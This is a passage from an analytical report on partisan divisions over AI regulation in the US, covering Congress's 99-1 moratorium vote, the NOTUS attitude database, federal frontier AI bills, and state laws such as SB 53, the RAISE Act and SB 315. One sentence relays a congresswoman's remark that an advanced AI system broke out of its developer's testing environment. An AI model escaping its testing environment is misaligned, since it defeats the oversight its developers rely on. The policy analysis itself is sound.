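Still, calling the vote staged goes too far. Opponents first needed enough votes to defeat the moratorium, and some had to come from Republicans, because Democrats and the independents together were four short of a majority. *Axios* also reported that Trump's advisers were split, with some worried about the states' power to protect children on social media. If defending the moratorium had been popular with Republican voters, some of the senators who had been ready to keep it would probably have voted for it even in a losing cause, as politicians often do. None did, except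 possibly Tillis. A year later, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, suggested that the proposal had drawn so much condemnation that Senate Republicans had almost no choice.

### Lopsided votes and the votes that never happened

The 99-1 vote shows that almost no senator wanted to go on record for this moratorium, in this bill, once it was clearly going to lose. It can't be used to rank senators by how much AI regulation they want, since Sanders and Cruz voted the same way. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the standard method for placing members of Congress on a left-right scale. Their method would exclude this vote, because it leaves out any roll call with less than 2.5% of members on the losing side as containing too little information about who disagrees with whom.

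The votes that leaders or sponsors kept off the floor would have been more informative. A vote on the Cruz-Blackburn compromise would have shown how many Republicans favored suspending state AI laws for five years with exceptions for children and artists. If Cruz was right that it would have passed easily, and Democrats had followed Cantwell in opposing it, it would have been a party-unity vote with a likeness score close to zero, held within a day or so of the 99-1 vote that people now cite as proof of agreement.

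Senators could force a vote on removing the moratorium only because reconciliation ends with a long session in which they may offer one amendment after another. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had said that his party would use the session to put Republicans on the record. House leaders have more control over amendments. The majority party dominates the Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments members may offer to a major bill. In a staff report, House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) complained that the committee had blocked seven in ten of the amendments submitted. The source is partisan, although the report counts Republican proposals among those blocked.

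That control hid a division among Republicans over the moratorium. Nearly every House Republican had just voted for the bill that contained it, but by June the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, opposed the provision, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Some of them might have voted with Democrats if Rivas's proposal had reached the floor. In the Senate, the decision to let everyone vote for removal probably hid some Republicans' support for the moratorium. The scores of 0.9 in the House and 98.1 in the Senate therefore overstate how united Republicans were, for the moratorium in the House and against it in the Senate.

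## Where members of Congress stand, and how they voted after July 2025

The 99-1 vote shows almost nothing about where individual members of Congress stand, so the evidence has to come from their public statements and the bills they sponsor. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, published a database based on both. It covers 256 senators and representatives, a little under half of Congress, and classifies each as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed.

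| Attitude to AI | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally critical | nearly 60% | under 15% | about +45 or wider |
| Generally positive | under 15% | nearly 70% | about −55 or wider |

Mathur counts 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, or 255 in all, one short of the stated total. The partisan gap on the positive side is about as wide as the public's gap on climate change. But the congressional figures depend on how a journalist sorted speeches and bills, so they aren't directly comparable to poll results.

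### How the database sorted members

Members who had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI usually went into the critical group. Mathur's examples are the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI regulation, and a warning from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that without new rules the executive branch could trample Americans' privacy. Members who had argued for deregulation to advance AI usually went into the positive group. Mathur's example is Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wrote an article supporting easier permitting for AI infrastructure.

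Wyden was talking about government surveillance and Lee about how quickly companies can build, so somebody could agree with both. The database puts many issues like these on a single scale, so a member's place on it depends partly on which subject they happened to speak about.

Mathur calls the method inherently subjective. Researchers who code political statements usually have two people code them separately and report how often they agree, but the article describes no such check. Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so most of the labels are based only on the public record.

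The replies changed the results for one party, the Democrats. The first version had a dozen more of them in the critical group, but their press staff soon began to call and write to say that "critical" oversimplified a nuanced position. Dave Min of California had said at a roundtable that he feared a revolution if Congress didn't think properly about AI. After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI innovation and also mentioned safety and jobs. Mathur moved Min and the others to "mixed".

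The twelve members make up 9% of the Democrats in the database. Without the change, nearly 70% of Democrats would have been labeled critical, about the same as the share of Republicans labeled positive. It's hard to say which version is more accurate, because a statement a press office writes when a reporter is about to publish a label is weak evidence of a member's views, but so is one vivid remark at a roundtable. Only one Democrat objected to the "positive" label, and the only Republican request came from a staff member who wanted their boss moved from mixed to positive. Republicans were evidently more comfortable being labeled supporters of AI than Democrats were being labeled critics.

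Mathur could sort only the half of Congress that had said or done enough about AI. Members who had said little probably have weaker views, so the gap across all of Congress is likely to be smaller than the one in the table.

### Liking AI and fearing it

A member with a positive label may still think AI is unsafe. Several Republicans told NOTUS they wanted government to stay mostly out of the way. Tom McClintock of California wrote that the less government was involved, the better, and Troy Downing of Montana wanted a more permissive approach than Democrats did. But no Republican Mathur interviewed favored having no regulation at all, and some who are enthusiastic about AI also talk about catastrophe.

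Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the 2025 moratorium, introduced a bill on frontier AI in July 2026, saying it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country ahead in AI. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican cosponsor, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

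The Democrats who worry most about AI don't dislike the technology either. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used the AI model Claude to extract and analyze statements by members of Congress, quotes Ted Lieu of California as acknowledging that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Lieu has a computer science degree. Don Beyer of Virginia, who objected to reassurances from people who don't take the risk seriously, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. Even Bernie Sanders, who sponsored a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, has said that AI isn't inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it.

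AI use also differs by party in Washington. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 69% of Republican policymakers and 57% of Democratic ones used it daily, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats didn't use it in their daily work. Policymakers do fairly similar work, so this fits Bloom and Makridis's finding that Democrats don't use AI more than Republicans in the same line of work. The survey can't show whether using AI makes policymakers friendlier to it or whether those already friendlier to it use it more.

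The NOTUS figures suggest that members of Congress disagree by party about how much to regulate AI, but that their beliefs about its dangers overlap more than the labels imply. Members look further apart by party than voters, whose partisan gap on whether government had done too little was 22 to 24 points in 2026. This fits Carmines and Stimson's expectation that politicians divide before voters do, although the two measures are too different to show how much further apart members are.

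### The task force of 2024

There is no earlier database to compare with Mathur's, so the evidence that Congress used to agree more comes mainly from members' memories and the report of a 2024 House task force. House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to the task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, and it published its 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of that year. Beyer, a member, told NOTUS that all 24 had backed the recommendations and that both parties had made a real push to do something.

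Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of that cooperation had since "ground to a halt". He blamed President Trump's decision to take a hands-off approach at the start of his second term. If he's right, this elite cue influenced politicians before it reached voters. But Magaziner belongs to the opposing party, and agreement was easy on the task force because its recommendations were nonbinding and its members were already interested in AI. The task force also listed the advantages and drawbacks of preemption without calling for it, which postponed the question that later divided its two leaders.

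### Preemption after the 99-1 vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding one to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats and some Republicans objected. In early December Scalise said that leaders would look for a different bill, so members never had to vote on the idea.

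Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place.

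The White House became more concerned about frontier AI in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Until then, Bullock writes, the administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and had mostly tried to block state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation was voluntary, as Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House remained skeptical of any plan to place strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

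Obernolte and Trahan were making the case for their own proposal, the Great American AI Act, which they released as a draft on June 4. Trahan had opposed the moratorium a year earlier. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override some state laws for three years, but unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange. It also included text from several existing bipartisan bills on subjects such as fraud and whistleblower protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption clause could override several state laws on AI developers, including three written for frontier developers.

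Many Democrats rejected the exchange. According to AM 860 The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*, Lieu, by then chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said the framework wouldn't work because it left out too many issues. He also said a Democratic commission on AI would propose its own framework by the end of the year. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

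The sponsors responded by narrowing the bill, and on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The act would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, the act would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally letting states regulate how people deploy and use AI.

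LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican sponsors of Obernolte's bill (Obernolte, Houchin and Scott Franklin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). These three Democrats, at least, were willing to accept preemption. Peters had objected to the ten-year moratorium but now praised uniform standards as better than a "fifty-state patchwork". Subramanyam called the bill imperfect and argued for something that could pass this Congress and get Trump's signature.

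The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan shows no later action in September. Other AI bills cleared committee but did not reach a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, 2026). Members of both parties pressed the leaders to act that month. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In the House, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Lieu and Obernolte, wrote to the leaders of both parties urging immediate action. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bills with support from both parties (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

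By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte's name was not on the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Trahan and Obernolte were still talking. They also note that none of the three main frontier AI bills then before Congress would preempt stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. After the midterm elections, Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, so they had less reason to concede preemption to win Republican support.

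Congress seems to have held no recorded vote on preemption alone since the 99-1 vote. Bill sponsorship is the nearest substitute, and it doesn't divide cleanly by party. In July 2026 three Democrats and three Republicans supported a form of preemption that Lieu's side of the Democratic Party opposed. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, later backed a bill that would do the opposite, partly because it would let Utah set its own safeguards.

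### Narrow harms and general oversight

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them quickly. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025. Both votes against came from Republicans, so about 99% of voting Republicans and every voting Democrat supported it, for a likeness score of about 99. Ted Cruz had introduced the bill in the Senate with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and a few weeks after it became law he was leading the fight for the moratorium.

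Cruz's position was consistent. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish abusive images and puts duties on the platforms that host them, but it doesn't tell AI companies how to build or test a model. Supporters of preemption made the same distinction elsewhere. Both the compromise Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn and Trump's instructions for preemption legislation exempted child safety laws.

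Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has sponsored both narrow and general AI bills. Republican John Curtis of Utah joined him on the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers children's use of chatbots (Office of Sen. John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*). Two Republicans, Jim Banks in the Senate and Bob Latta in the House, joined him on a bill to help AI developers share information about security threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). On December 3, Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. That bill had no Republican backer, but it was only a day old when Hashim and colleagues compared it with the others, and cosponsors often join later.

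Several of the other frontier bills differ from MONITOR in their sponsorship, which suggests that Republicans don't object to every kind of general oversight. The table counts the members listed as sponsors in the announcements and on LegiScan, including the lead sponsor.

| Proposal | What it deals with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE KIDS Act | Chatbots and children | 1 | 1 |
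| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, July 2026 | Sharing information about security threats | 2 | 2 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, March 2026 | Disclosure of how developers build and train models | 2 | 1 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Ability to slow or shut down powerful systems | 1 | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Audits and incident reports, with preemption | 3 | 3 |
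| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluations, no preemption of stronger state laws | 1 or more | 0 |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before release | 1 or more | 0 |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Government testing and binding safety standards | 2 | 1 |

Mike Lawler of New York was the Republican who helped introduce the transparency bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the shutdown bill with Lieu (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Moran's bill is about systems that could cause catastrophic harm, which is far from a narrow consumer issue.

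The SAFE AI Act is even harder to reconcile with a simple rule that Republicans accept only narrow measures. It was the only one of the three main bills pending in December with a Republican backer, Maloy, and Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, and the government could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities.

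Maloy's reasons are more modest than the bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said that companies building the most powerful systems should show they had done their homework, and that outsiders should check their work. She also endorsed an outline and then a discussion draft, which commits a member to less than a formal bill does. If Beyer introduced it with Jacobs and Maloy as his only cosponsors, Maloy alone would account for the 50% cross-party share.

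The better argument for a party divide is the small number of Republican sponsors. The frontier and transparency bills in the table had six between them: Lawler, Moran, Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin and Maloy. That is about 3% of House Republicans. Of the Republican members NOTUS could classify, nearly 70% were positive toward AI, and most of those preferred light regulation. More than 200 Republicans voted for the Take It Down Act, but six sponsors don't show that a frontier or transparency bill could win over half the party.

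But that comparison is uneven, because leaders have put the Take It Down Act to a vote but none of the frontier bills. Other narrow measures have also waited for votes. In the same week that Saxena described 11 AI bills that hadn't reached the House floor, the House did pass a bill on what data centers pay for electricity, according to Broadband Breakfast. Leaders seem more willing to schedule votes on harms that constituents can already see.

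Preemption may explain the loss of Republican sponsors better than the breadth of oversight does. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July FRONTIER Act included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, so three Republicans had already signed on to a bill with serious enforcement. In return, they got a uniform national standard. The revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer a sponsor. Other parts of the bill also changed, and he may yet return, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

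The Trump administration's position had also shifted since Mathur compiled the database. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Voting for the bill would put something close to Trump's own practice into law, which should be easier for a Republican than voting to restrain him, but no Republican had signed on as of December 4.

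## Votes on AI laws in state legislatures

Congress has held few recorded votes on AI, but state legislatures have been voting on AI bills since 2019. Some passed unanimously and others split the parties completely. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, look for the reasons. They argue that AI bills had no party sides of their own at first and could acquire them through four "partisan triggers":

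- the problem the bill addresses, because the parties already disagree about some problems, such as racial bias, but not about others, such as secrecy
- the policy tool, which can be anything from a duty to notify people to a ban
- the people and groups who testify and lobby
- the existing policy area the bill becomes part of, such as criminal justice or insurance

Sponsors can present a bill on facial recognition as a matter of policing, schools or privacy, and the parties may divide differently depending on which they choose. Jacobson and her co-authors call this choice "subsystem shopping".

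### Four cases in three states

A 2019 Idaho bill concerned software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, supporters spoke about racial bias, and opponents replied that the software didn't consider race. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys called bias in the software a theoretical problem that was holding up bail reform. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement but kept a rule opening the software's documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

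Chaney also had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. The coalition was central to drafting the bill, because its members lose business when courts release more people without bail. Republicans often listen to business, and in this case an industry that felt threatened by AI wanted regulation.

Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment for companies that let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview. These companies would have to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Republican Representative Wheeler defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". But a small group of Republicans in each chamber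 voted against it.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the agreement in 2019 was partly illusory. Some Democrats may have seen notification as a first step towards stricter rules, while some Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid them. If so, a bipartisan vote on a mild law is weak evidence of how the parties would vote on a stronger one.

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill requiring insurers to test their pricing algorithms for discrimination and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

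The next year's bill paused purchases of facial recognition systems by Colorado's police and public schools. All six academics who testified supported it, as did a representative of the state's police chiefs. Only a security industry group and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, testified against it. The bill won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had, including those of some vocal opponents of the earlier bill.

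The four triggers can explain each vote, but four cases are too few to show which trigger mattered most. The two Colorado bills differed on all four triggers. The policy tool seems to explain the Colorado votes least well, because more Republicans supported a pause on purchases than self-testing without enforcement, even though the pause is tougher.

Jacobson and her co-authors also argue that opportunities for cooperation have narrowed over time. The Illinois votes fit that pattern, but in Colorado the party-line vote came first. All the cases predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the argument about narrowing depends mostly on later events.

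### What state and local officials wanted

The same researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices answered a survey, a response rate of about 2%. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The table combines results from both projects.

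| Officials and survey | View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | +29 |
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Risks of AI in policing outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% | −3 |
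| Local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | +32 |
| Local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | +16 |

The state survey also asked whether to start regulating AI now or wait. Overall, 65% of legislators said now, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. But only 38% of Republicans wanted formal regulation, while 53% preferred that government monitor AI and offer incentives, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves.

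About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of at least 17 points. A sample this small could also have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 points on regulating now. Legislators who answer an emailed survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. No one from California or Texas responded, although both states later passed important AI laws.

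The local surveys are larger, and they repeated the same question. The gap between the parties halved between 2022 and 2023 because Republican support rose by 25 points and Democratic support by 9. If about 200 officials from each party answered each time, a change of more than about 12 points is unlikely to be chance, so the 16-point narrowing is probably real. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Republican officials may have become more willing to regulate AI after seeing what it could do. We can't tell from these results whether they wanted formal rules for AI companies or something milder.

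Hatz and colleagues also found that the parties differed less over AI's likely effects than over policy. State legislators' answers about risk and formal regulation followed a similar pattern, as did the positions of members of Congress in the NOTUS database.

### Frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB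 315 have similar aims.

The table compares the votes on these bills with those on Texas's main 2025 AI law. Democrats had the majority in every chamber except the two in Texas.

| Bill and chamber | Date | Yes–no | Yes votes from the minority party | Lowest possible likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly | August 2024 | 48–16 | 2 of 17 | 14 |
| SB 1047, California Senate | August 2024 | 30–9 | perhaps none of 9 | 0 |
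| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | June 2025 | 119–22 | at least 16 of 47 | 42 |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate | June 2025 | 58–1 | at least 17 of 22 | 94 |
| SB 53, California Assembly | September 2025 | 59–7 | 4 of 20 | 36 |
| SB 53, California Senate | September 2025 | 29–8 | perhaps none of 10 | 0 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate | May 2026 | 52–5 | at least 12 of 19 | 71 |
| SB 315, Illinois House | May 2026 | 110–0 | at least 32 of 40 | 100 |
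| HB 149, Texas House | April 2025 | 146–3 | at least 58 of 62 | 95 |
| HB 149, Texas Senate | May 2025 | 31–0 | 11 of 11 | 100 |

Most of the scores are minimums, calculated from the vote totals and each party's seat count. The Illinois Senate had 40 Democrats and 19 Republicans, so at least 12 of the 52 yes votes came from Republicans. The score would be lowest if all five no votes, and both senators who didn't vote, were Republicans. Republicans would then have split 12 to 5, or 71% in favor, and every Democrat would have voted yes, for a likeness score of 71.

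The names of the California Assembly members who voted yes narrow the possibilities. FastDemocracy lists them for SB 1047 in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and for SB 53 in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for SB 1047, and four Republicans voted for SB 53. The minimum scores are for the case in which as many of the no votes as possible came from Republicans.

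Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and his office called the final Senate vote on it bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Senate had nine Republicans and the bill drew nine no votes, so for each Republican who voted yes, a Democrat must have voted no. At most, a few members of each party crossed party lines.

### Did California's parties move closer together?

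California offers the best comparison over time because it is the only one of these states with votes on two frontier bills. Among Assembly members who voted, the minimum likeness score rose from 14 for SB 1047 to 36 for SB 53, which suggests that the parties moved closer together.

Counting the members who didn't vote reverses the result. A bill needs 41 yes votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Of all Democratic members, 74% voted for SB 1047 and 92% for SB 53, compared with 12% and 20% of Republicans. Support grew in both parties, but more among Democrats, so the likeness score calculated from these percentages fell from 38 to 28.

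Neither method is clearly right. At least nine Republicans didn't vote on SB 53. Some may have wanted to avoid opposing a popular bill, and others may have been absent. Two of the Democrats missing from the SB 1047 vote were ill, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Still, Democrats became more united, and most Republicans voted for neither bill.

SB 53 divided the parties more than routine bills did but less than one elections bill did. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) records several bills that passed 80 to 0 on the night of the SB 53 vote. The elections bill passed 60 to 19, with every Republican who voted opposing it, for a likeness score of zero.

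The California Senate's votes on SB 53 show that opposition can develop as a bill changes. In May 2025, senators approved an early version 37 to 0. The roll call in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that all ten Republicans voted yes, even though the bill's only two sponsors were Democrats (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). In September, the Senate approved the final version 29 to 8.

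The bill had grown in the meantime. A spring committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists no opponents and describes a version that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. The final version added safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The change fits the argument about policy tools, and it is better evidence than a comparison between states because the senators were the same.

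But opposition to SB 1047 also grew, even though amendments had softened the bill. The Senate passed it by 32 to 1 in May 2024 and by 30 to 9 in August. By then it had attracted national attention and heavy lobbying, which may also explain some of the later opposition to SB 53.

### Why Illinois agreed

Illinois came closest to consensus on a frontier AI bill. It was also the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California's SB 53 had included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Illinois still had the less partisan vote, which suggests that stricter requirements do not always divide the parties.

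Lobbying is a better explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to follow California and New York and create a national standard in practice. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to on AI. When the companies that a bill would regulate support it, Republicans lose a common reason to vote no.

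National politics may also have made the vote easier. CNHI notes that President Trump had recently floated an order on what AI developers should report, so Republicans in Illinois had no clear cue to oppose such rules.

Company support may help an AI bill win Republican votes, but it isn't always necessary, as New York's RAISE Act shows. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* describes intense lobbying by large AI companies and suggests that New York's bill had withstood it better than California's. Yet only one New York senator voted against the RAISE Act, and at least 16 Republicans in the Assembly voted for it, compared with four Republicans in California's Assembly for SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, so the bill legislators voted on in June was stronger than the law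 that took effect.

### Texas, Utah and Florida

The Texas law, HB 149, had near-unanimous support, but it deals with different risks from those covered by frontier safety laws. It bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully, and lets companies test new products under relaxed rules. An earlier proposal by the same Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, would have put broader duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions. Cutting those duties made the bill easier for Republicans to support, much as dropping the bias requirement did in Idaho. The 146-3 vote doesn't show how Texas Republicans would vote on a frontier safety law.

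In 2026, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. The White House told legislators it was categorically opposed to the bill, according to Axios, and the bill died without a final vote. In Florida, the state Senate passed, with support from both parties, AI protections that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, but the House did not take them up in the regular session.

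Republicans controlled both legislatures, so these were disagreements within the party. The Utah bill was also an early case of the Trump administration opposing a specific state measure, after the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The bill never reached a final vote, so the dispute does not appear in the roll calls.

### Larger studies and the bills that fail

*Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024), by Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues, covers many bills, which avoids some of the problems of comparing a few prominent ones. According to Jacobson and her co-authors, it suggests that legislators' party and ideology play a growing role in the politics of AI. The parties divided over bills on consumer protection, for example. But single-party control of a state's government didn't seem to explain which states adopted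 AI laws, while economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation did.

These findings are compatible because party can influence how individual legislators vote without determining whether a state passes AI laws, especially when many of those laws merely set up task forces or encourage innovation. State legislatures considered around 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022 and enacted 19 AI measures. Jacobson and her co-authors count only six of those 19 as creating new regulation.

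Studying only enacted laws can understate or overstate partisan division. Where the parties share power, bills that divide them usually fail, so the laws that pass make the parties seem to agree more than they do. A party with a large majority can pass a law without the other's votes, as Colorado's Democrats did with the insurance bill, so a study that takes most of its laws from such states may find more party-line votes than a study of all bills would.

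All the frontier bills in the table came from states where Democrats controlled both chambers, so Republicans could support or oppose a popular bill without changing the outcome. In California, for example, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and needed only 41 votes to pass a bill. A Republican majority would have to decide whether the bill passed, and its members would share responsibility for the costs to business and any conflict with the White House. Illinois's unanimous House vote is good evidence that Republicans there had no strong objection, but not that they would have passed the same law if they had been in charge.

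The California Assembly's journal records a vote that illustrates the problem. Early on September 13, 2025, hours after SB 53 passed, members rejected SB 295, a bill on companies' use of pricing algorithms, by 13 votes to 24. Democrats who voted favored it 13 to 5 and Republicans opposed it 19 to 0, so it was a party-unity vote with a likeness score of 28. But the other 42 Democrats didn't vote. If they had all voted yes, the bill would have passed easily despite Republican opposition.

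## News coverage of AI in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Few voters see roll calls on AI bills, so they are more likely to learn where the parties stand from the news. Between 2019 and 2021, liberal outlets wrote about AI more negatively than conservative ones. From 2022 to 2024, both reported many dangers, though often different ones. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count comparing coverage by outlets' political leaning for 2025 and 2026, when AI became a regular subject of political argument.

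### How researchers compare outlets

Most studies start with outside ratings of news outlets. AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, which both publish such ratings, use a five-step scale from left to right. A single rating for an outlet can hide large differences between its articles. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that instead uses a language model to score each article for tone and for how closely it matches Republican or Democratic views.

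The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* (2026) measured the amount of television coverage by counting the seconds that chosen words appeared on screen on CNN, Fox News and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) between January 2025 and June 2026. Trump's name was visible for about 3,116 hours on MS NOW and 2,183 on Fox News. MS NOW is the most liberal of the three channels, so these counts don't measure approval.

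The amount of coverage a problem gets does not measure how serious it is. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), a later paper on the same scoring tool, cites research showing that coverage of crime and health risks is unrelated to the official rates, or even moves in the opposite direction. Editors choose how much space to give a danger, so outlets can cover it more or less even if every story is accurate.

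To measure tone, researchers usually use software that counts positive and negative words from fixed lists. This method can handle thousands of articles, but it may score an enthusiastic report about AI that catches criminals as negative because the report mentions crime. Identifying framing still requires reading the articles, though researchers increasingly use language models to do it.

An article's tone doesn't reliably show how much attention it pays to AI risk, since a calm article can explain why some researchers fear human extinction. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, measured tone and language about the future separately in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Tone became slightly more negative, by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, while the balance of hopeful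 over fearful language about the future rose by nearly as much.

### Before ChatGPT

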